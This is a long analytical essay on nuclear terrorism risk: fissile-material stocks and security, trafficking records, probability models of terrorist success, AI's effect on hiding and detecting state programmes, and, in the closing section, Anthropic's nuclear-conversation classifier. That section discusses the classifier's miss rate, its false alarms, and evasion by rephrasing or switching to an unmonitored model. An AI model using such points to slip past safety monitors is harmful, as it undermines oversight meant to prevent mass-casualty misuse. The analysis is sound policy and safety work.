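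The HEU stock is slowly shrinking, but the plutonium stock is growing. Civilian plutonium rose by about 5 tonnes during 2024, to 379 tonnes. Russia and the United States agreed after the Cold War to get rid of some of their surplus weapon material, but that effort has stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the plutonium to industry instead. Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October.

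### What the official thresholds mean

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material needed for a nuclear explosive device. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security nonprofit in Washington, puts this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of HEU, though the second figure counts only the U-235 in the HEU. Counting only U-235 probably explains Grossi's estimate that Iran's missing uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs. If all 440.9 kg is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

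The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on guarding civilian material, sets lower thresholds. It sorts material into three categories by type and amount. Category I, which requires the strictest protection, begins at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of U-235 in HEU.

The two sets of figures differ because they have different purposes. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect, and governments use Category I to decide where to put their strongest protection. Neither is a measure of how much material a particular device would need, although news reports often treat the significant quantity as one.

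The significant quantity is still useful for judging scale. The world's separated plutonium amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities, and a terrorist group would need roughly one. Last year's growth in civilian plutonium alone was more than 600. So when experts call material the main barrier for terrorists, they mean the guards, accounting and law that keep it out of reach. Unlike the physics of enrichment, these protections can weaken in a few years.

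### How states protect it

Governments protect nuclear material in layers, so that a failure in one layer doesn't expose it. Barriers and alarms are meant to detect and delay an intruder until an armed force arrives. Operators also keep records of the material they hold and vet the people who work with it. The rules become stricter as the material becomes more useful for a weapon. The IAEA publishes the benchmark guidance, but each government writes its own rules and decides how strictly to enforce them.

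The original convention mainly covered material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, which 47 countries have yet to ratify, extended it to civilian material that a country uses, stores or moves at home. These agreements do not cover military material. In 2016 militaries held more than 80% of all weapon-usable material, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Experts warn that nuclear risks may be increasing*. Militaries may well guard it better than companies would, but outsiders have few ways to check.

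The surest protection against theft is to remove the material. Engineers can convert many research reactors to run on uranium that isn't suitable for weapons, and the owners can then send their HEU away or have it diluted. Former US senator Sam Nunn recalled in a 2016 Exchange Monitor report that 52 countries had weapon-usable material in 1992. Only 22 now have a kilogram or more.

Most of that progress is more than a decade old. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) lists seven countries that had removed or greatly reduced their stocks in about two years: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam. Only Uzbekistan followed in the next two years, according to NTI. Most countries that still have material have military or commercial reasons to keep it, so the next removals will probably be harder to negotiate.

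The Nuclear Security Summits held between 2010 and 2016 put pressure on governments to act, helped strengthen the criminal law on nuclear theft, and brought more money to the IAEA's security work. But The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says that the risk of nuclear terrorism "persists and evolves".

NTI regularly scores countries on how well they secure their material. NTI (2026), the latest index, published on 15 September 2026, reports a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapon-usable material. The American score fell from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest drop for any country between editions, and Russia's fell by seven points to 47, according to SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a South Korean news report. Iran scored 31 and North Korea came last with 25. The median score of countries with material had already fallen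 in the previous edition, for the first time, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*.

NTI says Russia fell mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more weapon-usable material, about 4,000 kg since 2023. It says the United States fell mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear facilities, has become less independent.

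These scores are a poor guide to whether a particular theft would succeed. NTI works from public information such as laws, regulations and treaty commitments, and it cannot watch how guards perform. Most American weapon material also belongs to the Department of Energy, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate. A ten-point fall suggests that an independent regulator is less likely to catch future mistakes in the civilian sector, but it doesn't mean that American plutonium has become much easier to steal.

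According to NTI, insiders (employees, contractors or guards with legitimate access) have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Strong physical barriers therefore protect material less completely than they may seem to. Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapon-usable material require employees to report suspicious behaviour.

### What the trafficking record shows

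The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the database contained 4,626 incidents from 1993 through the end of 2025, of which 359 were classed as confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA says this group also includes scams and fraud, so some of the sellers did not have dangerous material.

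Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, including ordinary uranium that would need enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*. The others mostly involved industrial or medical sources and contaminated scrap metal, some of which could be used in a dirty bomb.

Cases with HEU or plutonium are rarer still. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* breaks down 290 cases of trafficking or malicious intent from 1993 to 2019. Twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. "Enriched uranium" can also mean ordinary reactor fuel, so at most 12 of these cases involved HEU.

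The amounts seized were small. The best-known seizures date from 1994, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when control over its material was weak. That August, German police seized about 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport, less than a twentieth of a significant quantity. In December, Czech police found about 2.7 kg of HEU in Prague, roughly a tenth of one. Later seizures of HEU in Georgia and Moldova, between 2003 and 2011, each involved less than 200 grams.

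The IAEA says confirmed trafficking remains rare and largely opportunistic, involving small quantities and sellers who want money. It also reports a long-term decline in incidents involving nuclear material. One would expect both findings if protection worked and there were few serious buyers.

The database would look much the same if successful thefts were missing from it. States report voluntarily, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), and a government may not want to disclose that it has lost plutonium. Reports can also arrive years late. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, an increase the IAEA attributes to retrospective reporting, according to Environment Africa Magazine (2026). Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. For about a quarter of all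 incidents in the database, the reporting state gave too little information to tell whether trafficking was involved.

A government also cannot report a loss it hasn't noticed. Matthew Bunn points out that in almost all the known thefts of HEU and plutonium, nobody had reported the material missing before police seized it. The Soviet Union never had a complete and accurate inventory, so its successor states had no reliable record to check their stocks against.

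The police are also more likely to catch an amateur who steals a few grams and looks for a buyer than a thief who already has a buyer and doesn't need to advertise. The amateur may well meet an undercover officer, as the sellers in Munich did. The seizures therefore provide a lot of evidence about opportunists and very little about organised theft for a particular group, if that has ever happened.

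None of this is evidence that such a theft has happened. If somebody had stolen enough material for a bomb in the 1990s and sold it to terrorists, we might expect to have seen some sign of it after thirty years. That we haven't is modestly reassuring, although somebody who never found a buyer could still have stolen material. The record supports the view that getting enough material is very hard, but we can't use it to calculate how often people succeed.

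### Two groups that tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best test of what money and education can do without access to fissile material. In 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The cult had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, members with science degrees and thousands of followers in Russia. One of its leaders asked in a note how much a nuclear warhead would cost. In 1993 the cult bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there.

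As far as anyone knows, Aum never obtained any HEU or plutonium. Even if the cult had mined uranium successfully, it would still have had to enrich it. The cult turned to chemical and biological weapons. Its biological programme failed and its sarin was impure, so it might have struggled to build a nuclear device even with weapon-usable material.

Al-Qaeda tried to buy weapons-grade uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), a former military officer asked $1.5 million for a cylinder that he said contained the material. Al-Qaeda apparently bought the cylinder and then discovered that it was bogus.

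Osama bin Laden was still interested in nuclear weapons in August 2001, when he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. In his memoir *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), the former CIA director George Tenet recounts that one of the scientists told bin Laden that getting fissile material would be the hardest part. Bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had it. Nobody has found evidence that he did, and al-Qaeda lost its base in the American invasion a few months later.

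Both failures fit the materials premise, but they are only two cases, and both groups had other problems. Neither group reached the stage where its designers had to produce a working weapon. Al-Qaeda also lost its sanctuary, so we don't know what it would have done with a few more years.

### Why price matters less than access

Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated in "The Bomb in the Backyard" (*Foreign Policy*, 2006) that a terrorist group could acquire HEU from someone else and build a crude nuclear device for a total of no more than about $10 million. Aum could have paid that many times over.

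Material took most of the Manhattan Project's money, but the share it would take of a terrorist's budget is the least reliable part of any estimate of that budget. HEU has no open market and therefore no market price, and nobody has published the terms of a completed sale of enough material for a bomb. The prices in court cases are mostly what a seller hoped to get, often from a police officer, or what a swindler charged for something else.

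John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is greatly exaggerated, argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the real cost could be far higher. Each corrupt official or smuggler in the plot could demand a fortune, and any of them could betray the others. He may be right, since a budget for equipment and wages leaves out much of what it takes to keep a criminal conspiracy together. But the higher cost would matter only if the group could find material for sale.

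Zimmerman and Lewis's figure is more informative about the rest of the project. The Livermore design took about three person-years, which at $100,000 a year per physicist would cost $300,000, or 3% of a $10 million budget. An AI model that did all the design work for free would barely reduce the money a group had to raise.

Offering more money for HEU produces a seller less reliably than it would in an ordinary market. A higher offer also attracts swindlers and intelligence officers, and the buyer may have no reliable way to tell them from a real seller until it's too late. Most people with legitimate access to the material have careers and pensions to lose and would face long prison sentences if caught, and the few who might sell have no safe way to find a buyer.

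A group can also gain access through events it did not cause. If a government that holds HEU collapsed, or an official handed some over for ideological reasons, a group with modest funds might get it cheaply. That group would no longer face the main barrier, though others still would, and AI help with design would start to matter.

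## How much AI help could change the odds

A group that already has fissile material would gain far more from AI help with design than a group without it. How much more depends on how the steps of a weapon project combine.

### A weakest link or a chain

In a weakest-link model, the odds of success depend only on the hardest step, so help with design does not improve the odds for a group without fissile material. People who call material the binding constraint usually mean something like this.

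A chain model multiplies the chances of success at each step to get the chance of finishing the project. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting fissile material and, if it succeeds, a 20% chance of designing and building a device that works. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If AI help raises the 20% to 40%, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 2,500. These numbers, like most of the probabilities below, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

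The two models give the same result if the chance of getting material is zero, but different results if it is merely small. In the example, AI help adds 1 in 5,000 to the group's chance of success. The same help would raise the chance for a group that already had the material from 20% to 40%, an increase a thousand times as large. So if material is very hard to get, AI help with design adds a small but nonzero amount of danger.

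In this chain, help would matter most at the least likely step, because making a step certain divides the overall chance of success by that step's old chance. A perfect design and flawless construction would together make this group five times as likely to succeed, while guaranteed access to material would make it a thousand times as likely.

### Mueller's twenty steps

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, counts 20 steps in the kind of plot that most experts consider most likely, in which terrorists obtain HEU illegally, build a crude device and smuggle it to a target. He gives the terrorists a 50% chance at each step, which he thinks is absurdly generous, so their chance of completing all 20 is 1 in 1,048,576. At one in three per step, which he finds more realistic, it is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

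Getting precise blueprints is only one of the 20 steps. If an AI model made that step certain, the odds would double to about 1 in 524,000. If it somehow made the construction step certain as well, the odds would double again to a still remote 1 in 262,000.

An AI model that helped a little with every step would raise the odds more. Increasing the chance of success at each of the 20 steps from 50% to 60% would multiply the overall odds by about 38 (1.2 to the 20th power), to roughly 1 in 27,000. Help across many steps is plausible, because a general-purpose assistant can help with a lot of ordinary work, such as planning and translation. But many of Mueller's steps depend on conspirators staying loyal and strangers not becoming curious, and a chatbot has little influence over that. If AI raised only five of the 20 steps to 60%, the overall odds would rise about two and a half times.

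AI might indirectly affect some of the human steps by making a smaller team possible. Allison and Herzog think language models may soon substitute for some of the skilled people weapon projects have traditionally needed. A smaller team has fewer members who might talk or lose their nerve, but also fewer who can catch a mistake. If it relies on a commercial AI service, the provider might notice what the team is doing.

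Mueller's odds depend heavily on how he divides the plot into steps. He says his list could have been longer, because some entries combine several tasks. Splitting a 50% step into two 50% steps would halve the odds without changing the plot. He also cites two analysts who used shorter lists. Michael Levi's has ten steps at 80% each, which gives about a 10% chance of success, and Brian Jenkins's has three at 50%, which gives 12.5%.

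Another difficulty is that the steps aren't independent. A group that has managed the first ten is probably unusually capable, so its chance at the eleventh should be better than average. Mueller tried to choose steps that barely affect one another, and he accepts that he didn't entirely succeed. He argues that this hardly matters because the odds are so long: even a thousandfold correction to 1 in 3.5 billion leaves 1 in 3.5 million.

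The correction could be much larger than a thousandfold. Suppose half of all groups have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%. But a group in the stronger half would complete all 20 steps about 12% of the time, so a group picked at random would have about a 6% chance, rather than one in a million. Even if only one group in a thousand had a 90% chance at each step and the rest had no chance, a random group's chance would be about 1 in 8,000.

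If groups differ this much, the most important question is whether AI could make a hopeless group excellent. The biology trial with mid-2025 models found no change that large among beginners, but it tested laboratory work, and the models have improved since.

A setback at one step can also make later steps harder for the terrorists. If the owner of stolen uranium notices the loss quickly, the police will be looking for the material during every later step. Mueller adds that each failed plot reveals weaknesses that governments can fix.

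### Bunn's more pessimistic model

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, also multiplies probabilities, but he uses fewer steps and gets a much higher risk. In his main example, the world has two terrorist groups with some chance of success, and each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year. The attempt could be theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, a black-market purchase or a gift from a state. The average chance of success, weighted by how likely a group is to try each route, is 20%. A group that succeeds has a 40% chance of turning what it got into a working explosive and, if it does, a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it.

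Multiplying 20%, 40% and 70% gives a 5.6% chance that each attempt leads to a nuclear terrorist attack. With 0.6 attempts expected a year, the chance of an attack is a little over 3% a year and 29% over ten years.

Bunn calls his figures one plausible set and says that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. If he halves both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making it work, the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 8%. His assumption that each group makes an attempt in 30% of years is also uncertain. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which would suggest 10% to 20%, and he raised the figure to allow for undetected attempts. At 15%, the ten-year risk would be about 16%.

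Design help matters a good deal if Bunn's numbers are right. They give a group a 40% chance of succeeding at the step that includes designing and building the weapon. If AI made success at that step certain, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to about 60%, though a perfect design alone would do less because the group would still have to build the weapon. Raising the chance from 40% to 50% would increase the ten-year risk to 35%. Bunn also gives a group a one in five chance of getting the material each time it tries, so anyone who accepts these figures can't dismiss AI help with design on the grounds that material is too hard to get.

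Modest improvements in counterterrorism also compound. Bunn imagines a policy that removes one group in five and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. He calculates that the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to 9.4%, but he seems to have used the yearly probability where he needed the probability per attempt. With the probability per attempt, the risk falls to about 15%, which is still a reduction of almost half.

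Bunn's estimate of 5.6% per attempt is nearly 59,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Raising the terrorists' chance of success at each of Mueller's 20 steps from 50% to 87% would be enough to close that gap. Terrorists have hardly ever attempted these steps, so nobody has data good enough to distinguish 50% from 87%.

The historical record doesn't settle the disagreement either. Terrorists have not exploded a nuclear device in the twenty years since Bunn published his model, as Mueller would expect. But Bunn's numbers also gave about a 50% chance of twenty years without such an attack, so the record favours Mueller's view only modestly. It is stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, which would give only a 12% chance of twenty years without an attack. An article from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, uses that 10% figure to illustrate how a risk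 can build up to near certainty over 50 years.

*Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, a shorter version in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Mueller's argument that terrorists are unlikely to build a nuclear device, cites two Swiss physicists, Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, who thought the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". If they are right, the danger today is lower than Bunn supposed, but AI could increase it by a larger factor. A model that raised a group's chance of building a device from 1% to 10% would multiply the danger by ten, whereas if the chance were already 40%, AI could multiply it by two and a half at most. A capable model might help with the precise blueprints and redesign that Wirz and Egger say are needed, but it can do less to help with the physical work, which they call difficult, dangerous and exacting.

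AI could also increase the number of attempts. Bunn expects many terrorist groups to act when they think they have a good chance of success. A group that believes an AI model can handle the rest might therefore try to get fissile material, and could steal some even if it is wrong about the model.

### When the material is already there

AI is more likely to affect how soon a state gets a bomb than whether it could ever build one. A state can work on the design while it produces material, so the slower task determines when it gets a bomb. Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that an industrial country would need eight years to produce highly enriched uranium, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought a competent team could develop a reliable weapon in about two. If AI cut those two years to one, the country would still wait eight years for its uranium.

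With AI help, a country that already had the uranium would get its weapon in one year instead of two, because only design and construction would be holding it up. The same help would be useless to a country that still lacked the uranium, as Libya did. Iran may be close to having what it needs, if it can still reach its enriched uranium. Halving the time is a generous assumption, because much of the two years would go into making and testing parts.

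Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. Not all of them have a stock of it. For those that do, the main barrier is the political decision to build a weapon, which a government might find more tempting if AI shortened the work that follows.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* suggests that there may be some level of technology at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. One of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", removes the materials barrier by supposing that people can make a nuclear explosion from ordinary things. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom says governments might then ban research in nuclear physics, or try to eliminate all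 glass, metal or sources of electric current. Societies might break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another.

In that world, anyone can get the materials, so knowledge is the only barrier left. An AI model that could explain the method would put a bomb within reach of anyone who asked. In Bunn's example, two groups worldwide could plausibly succeed, whereas with easy nukes, a country of 50 million adults would have 50 potential bombers if one adult in a million wanted to commit mass murder.

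No AI model can remove the need for fissile material, because it can't change which materials can produce a nuclear explosion. But it might make fissile material easier to produce, or help someone steal material that others have made.

### Whether AI could help people get the material

The VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum organised a series of discussions about theft in 2025. According to Lackner and Kara, representatives of AI companies and nuclear security experts met online in July and October, and the organisers consulted other specialists separately. But the Frontier Model Forum says in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that some of the workshops took place in person. The participants concentrated on theft of material in the most strictly protected category and on sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. They did not cover weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear facilities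 themselves use.

The experts worried most about how quickly AI models can gather and make sense of scattered public information. Civilian nuclear operators and regulators publish a great deal, partly because the public wants to know that plants are safe. Publishing so much may have been less risky when outsiders had to request documents and read them by hand. The experts generally expected AI to help more with preparing an attack than with carrying one out, and to make existing kinds of attack quicker and more effective without creating entirely new ones. At the facilities that matter most, a thief would probably still have to get inside.

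Some experts doubted how much of this was new, since older software could already sift through large amounts of data. The Forum describes AI as a possible "accelerant" to existing threats. Neither account reports an experiment comparing people planning with and without a model, so these are informed opinions, and the size of the effect is unknown.

Even modest help in getting material could matter because material is the main barrier. In Bunn's example, raising the chance of getting material from 20% to 25% has the same effect on the ten-year risk as raising the chance of turning it into a working weapon from 40% to 50%. However, operators can use the same models to find out what their own publications reveal, and remove some of it.

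A state could instead use AI to help produce fissile material. Allison and Herzog suggest that language models, together with 3D printing, might help a government make parts that export controls prevent it from buying. They accept that no company has a commercial reason to train a model for secret nuclear work. But companies do have reasons to make general-purpose models better at mathematics, programming and science, and Allison and Herzog think these improvements will also bring useful nuclear skills.

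Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complicated equipment, missing practical skills and weak institutions have slowed such programmes before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare these people to the Ukrainian drone racers who became the core of their country's military drone operations.

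The comparison isn't very persuasive. A pilot who crashes a cheap drone can try again the same afternoon, whereas an enrichment plant takes years to build and needs a large organisation, which Libya lacked. A model might still save a country more time than the information in Union Carbide's estimates would have, since people can ask it questions as problems arise.

Kemp's history also suggests a limit to how much AI could add. If most industrial countries have been able to build simple centrifuges without help since the 1980s, they have little need for AI to explain how. Less industrial countries could gain more from an explanation, but they are less likely to have the engineers and institutions to act on it.

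### Hiding a programme and finding it

AI could make a secret nuclear programme harder to notice. A programme that needs fewer specialists has fewer people who might defect or talk, and one that relies more on computer simulation may need fewer tests that outsiders could observe.

AI could help inspectors and intelligence services too. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and heat sensors in orbit can detect warmth from reactors or enrichment plants. Analysts can't look at every picture, but software can direct them to the few that show changes. Early attempts to automate the analysis of heat images show some promise, according to Allison and Herzog, but the task remains difficult because governments disguise their nuclear sites.

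Other uses are further along. The organisation preparing to enforce the treaty banning nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining measurements of ground tremors, low-frequency sound, underwater sound and radioactive particles. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to look for suspicious purchases in trade, shipping and financial records. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring, where a program can search hours of video and flag anything unusual for an inspector.

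Investigators have an advantage over a secret programme because it must hide every trace, while they may need to find only one. The probabilities multiply as they do in Mueller's chain, but here this favours the inspectors. If a programme leaves ten independent traces, each with a 10% chance of exposing it, it has a 35% chance of staying hidden. If AI raises the chance for each trace to 15%, the programme's chance of staying hidden falls to 20%.

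False alarms reduce that advantage. Suppose an AI system checks a million shipments, ten of which belong to a secret weapons programme. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent shipments, investigators will have to sort through about a thousand false alarms to find the nine real cases. That is far fewer than a million shipments, but it could still be more than a small agency can handle.

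Inspectors may also be slower to adopt AI than a government with a secret programme, which can start using a commercial model on the day a company releases it. Allison and Herzog point out that international agencies have to satisfy governments worried about sovereignty and companies worried about secrets, and must check that a new method is reliable before using it in an accusation. In the past, detection mostly improved in bursts after a crisis. For example, governments gave inspectors broader powers after the discovery of how much Iraq had hidden before 1991.

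### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog model this contest mathematically. They score the world's ability to hide a nuclear programme (P) and its ability to detect one (D), and call the difference, P minus D, the Relative Advantage Index. In 2025 they set P at 20 and D at 50, because most experts think detection is well ahead. The scores have no natural unit, and only the gap between them matters.

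The hiding score rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve, P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is the number of years since 2025 and g sets the speed of progress. It climbs quickly at first and levels off at 120, a cap that represents limits even excellent software can't overcome, such as the amount of material a plant can process. Allison and Herzog try three values of g, corresponding to technology that doubles in ability every 36, 25 or 7 months. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and another 4 after seven. In a more ambitious "moonshot" version, it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years.

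The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap between the hiding score, P, and the detection score, D. In the ordinary version it is 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))). The article prints the formula elsewhere with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, because better hiding would then make a programme easier to detect. Detection is nearly certain while D is well ahead, and the chance drops to about 10% soon after P takes the lead. The article also assumes that a state somewhere starts a secret programme about once every 20 years. In some versions that rate can rise as much as fourfold once hiding has a large lead, because more governments are tempted to try.

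The table gives the resulting chance that at least one secret programme goes undetected within ten years.

| Speed of progress in hiding | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

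Early investment in detection removes nearly all the risk if AI progress is slow and about half of it if progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, early investment makes little difference unless more states are tempted, and even then a large risk remains.

The results depend closely on the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. Once hiding overtakes detection, the chance of detection falls so quickly that the first column depends almost entirely on the year this happens. The expected number of undetected programmes is roughly 0.05 attempts a year, times a 90% chance of escaping notice, times the number of years that hiding is ahead. However fast AI improves, this can't exceed 0.45 over ten years, which corresponds to a 36% chance of at least one undetected programme. The much higher figures for fast progress come from the assumption that up to four times as many states will try, which Allison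 and Herzog say rests on "plausibility rather than precedent".

The article's choice of limits also favours hiding in the long run. The hiding score can rise to 120, whereas the detection score stops at 59 in the ordinary version and 82 in the moonshot. Even the most reassuring result in the table depends on ending the comparison after ten years. By the article's formula, the slowest hiding curve passes 82 about four months later.

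Allison and Herzog tested how much their results change when they vary their assumptions, but they report these tests inconsistently. They say in one place that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, and in another that cutting it from 25% to 5% raises the risk by only about a quarter. The second statement fits their equations. The first can't be right, because going from 10% to 15% lowers the chance of escaping detection only from 90% to 85%.

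Their estimate of one attempt every 20 years is better grounded, although still rough. It assumes each of about ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. That rate is close to the historical one, since two new programmes, in Iran and Syria, came to light between 1991 and 2024. But that count leaves out any undiscovered programmes.

The model provides little evidence on whether fissile material is the main barrier, because it has no separate steps for producing the uranium, designing the weapon or building it. It also counts a programme that escapes detection as a success even if its engineers would have failed. The 7-month doubling time comes from measurements of some AI abilities, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at a similar pace. By using a smooth curve for hiding and steps for detection, the model also assumes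 that AI mainly helps the side that is hiding. If inspectors adopted new AI models as quickly as governments hiding a programme, hiding might never get ahead of detection.

Allison and Herzog offer their model as a way to think about policy, not as a prediction. Its most useful lesson may be that a better detector helps much more if it arrives before hiding gets ahead of detection. They conclude that if AI progresses very fast, governments will also have to restrict the technologies that help a secret programme and give states fewer reasons to want the bomb. Reducing demand for nuclear weapons is the safer approach because it works at any speed of progress. In their equations, halving the rate at which states try halves the expected number of undetected programmes in every scenario.

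## Controls on AI help with nuclear weapons

If access to fissile material is the main barrier to building a nuclear weapon, it is fair to ask why AI companies and governments should restrict what chatbots tell people about weapon design.

One reason to restrict design help is that nobody knows in advance who will get the material. If a government that holds highly enriched uranium collapsed and some of its stock went missing, design help could start to matter within weeks. By then it would be too late to remove the ability from models that people had already downloaded. Restrictions can also provide a useful warning, even if the model's answers are worthless. A group may ask about design before it has any material, and a company that notices could alert the police in time to stop a theft.

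A safeguard that covers only weapon design doesn't cover help with enriching uranium or planning a theft of fissile material. That help matters more if the material is harder to get than a design.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-known safeguard is the classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025, which labels conversations as they happen. Anthropic built it from the agency's list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

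In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of conversations correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and never flagged a harmless one. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the classifier mislabelled harmless conversations, but its corrected version says the other 5.2% of harmful conversations passed as harmless. A missed conversation may help someone trying to build a weapon, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and may inconvenience a student of nuclear engineering.

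The classifier's only errors in the test were missed harmful conversations, which made up 3.8% of all the conversations and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the test can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of zero.

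The difference is very large on real traffic because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are real |
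|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

Even a classifier that correctly labelled 99.9% of harmless conversations would produce more than a hundred false alarms for every real case. The 96.2% overall accuracy doesn't show how well the classifier would work here, because most of the conversations in that test were harmful. With the traffic in this example, a program that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.999% accurate without detecting any harmful ones.

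The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic corrected the mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. This remedy is sensible, because if the false-positive rate were 0.1% and a second check removed 99% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain alongside the 95 real cases, few enough for people to read. But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for real traffic, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest.

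Anthropic reports one success outside the original test. Some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than a test the classifier's builders had planned, although red-teamers have less reason to disguise their prompts than a real plotter would.

Long projects are easier to catch than single questions. If Anthropic monitored one conversation in ten, the classifier would have about a 9% chance of catching a given harmful one. Over ten harmful conversations, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 63% if each conversation were an independent test. The tests might not be independent, because a user who found a way of asking that the classifier missed could keep using it.

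The same user could also switch to another company's model. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. Wider adoption would help with commercial services, but a company can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

### Whether probing is a sound basis for a safeguard

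Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal, also objects more broadly to safeguards built from red-teaming. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares AI testing with the methods engineers use for aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants. In those fields, somebody first decides how often a system may fail in a particular use, and engineers then collect evidence that it stays within that limit. AI developers instead probe a model for harmful answers and patch what they find. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such probing can't show that a system is safe, and that the resulting safeguards have repeatedly proved "insufficient and brittle".

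They wrote four months before Anthropic announced its classifier, and mainly about military uses of AI, but their argument points to a weakness in the classifier. If NNSA staff questioned a version of Claude that knew little about weapons, they would have got few dangerous answers whatever they asked. That result would not show that the staff had asked everything a capable plotter might ask a more capable model. A list of indicators based on those sessions could have gaps that neither the agency nor Anthropic would notice.

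The paper also reproduces a scale that engineers use to rate safety systems. The lowest of its four levels allows a system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. A classifier that misses 5.2% of harmful conversations would meet the lowest level only if real plotters write like the invented ones.

Anthropic's stated reasons for building the classifier answer part of this. A company preparing for more capable models needs such a tool before any of them is dangerous, and tests at that stage are bound to be inconclusive. Anthropic also presents the classifier as one layer among several and calls the results preliminary. NNSA staff know from their own work what weapon development involves, so their list of suspicious topics can be good even if the model they tested lacked that knowledge.

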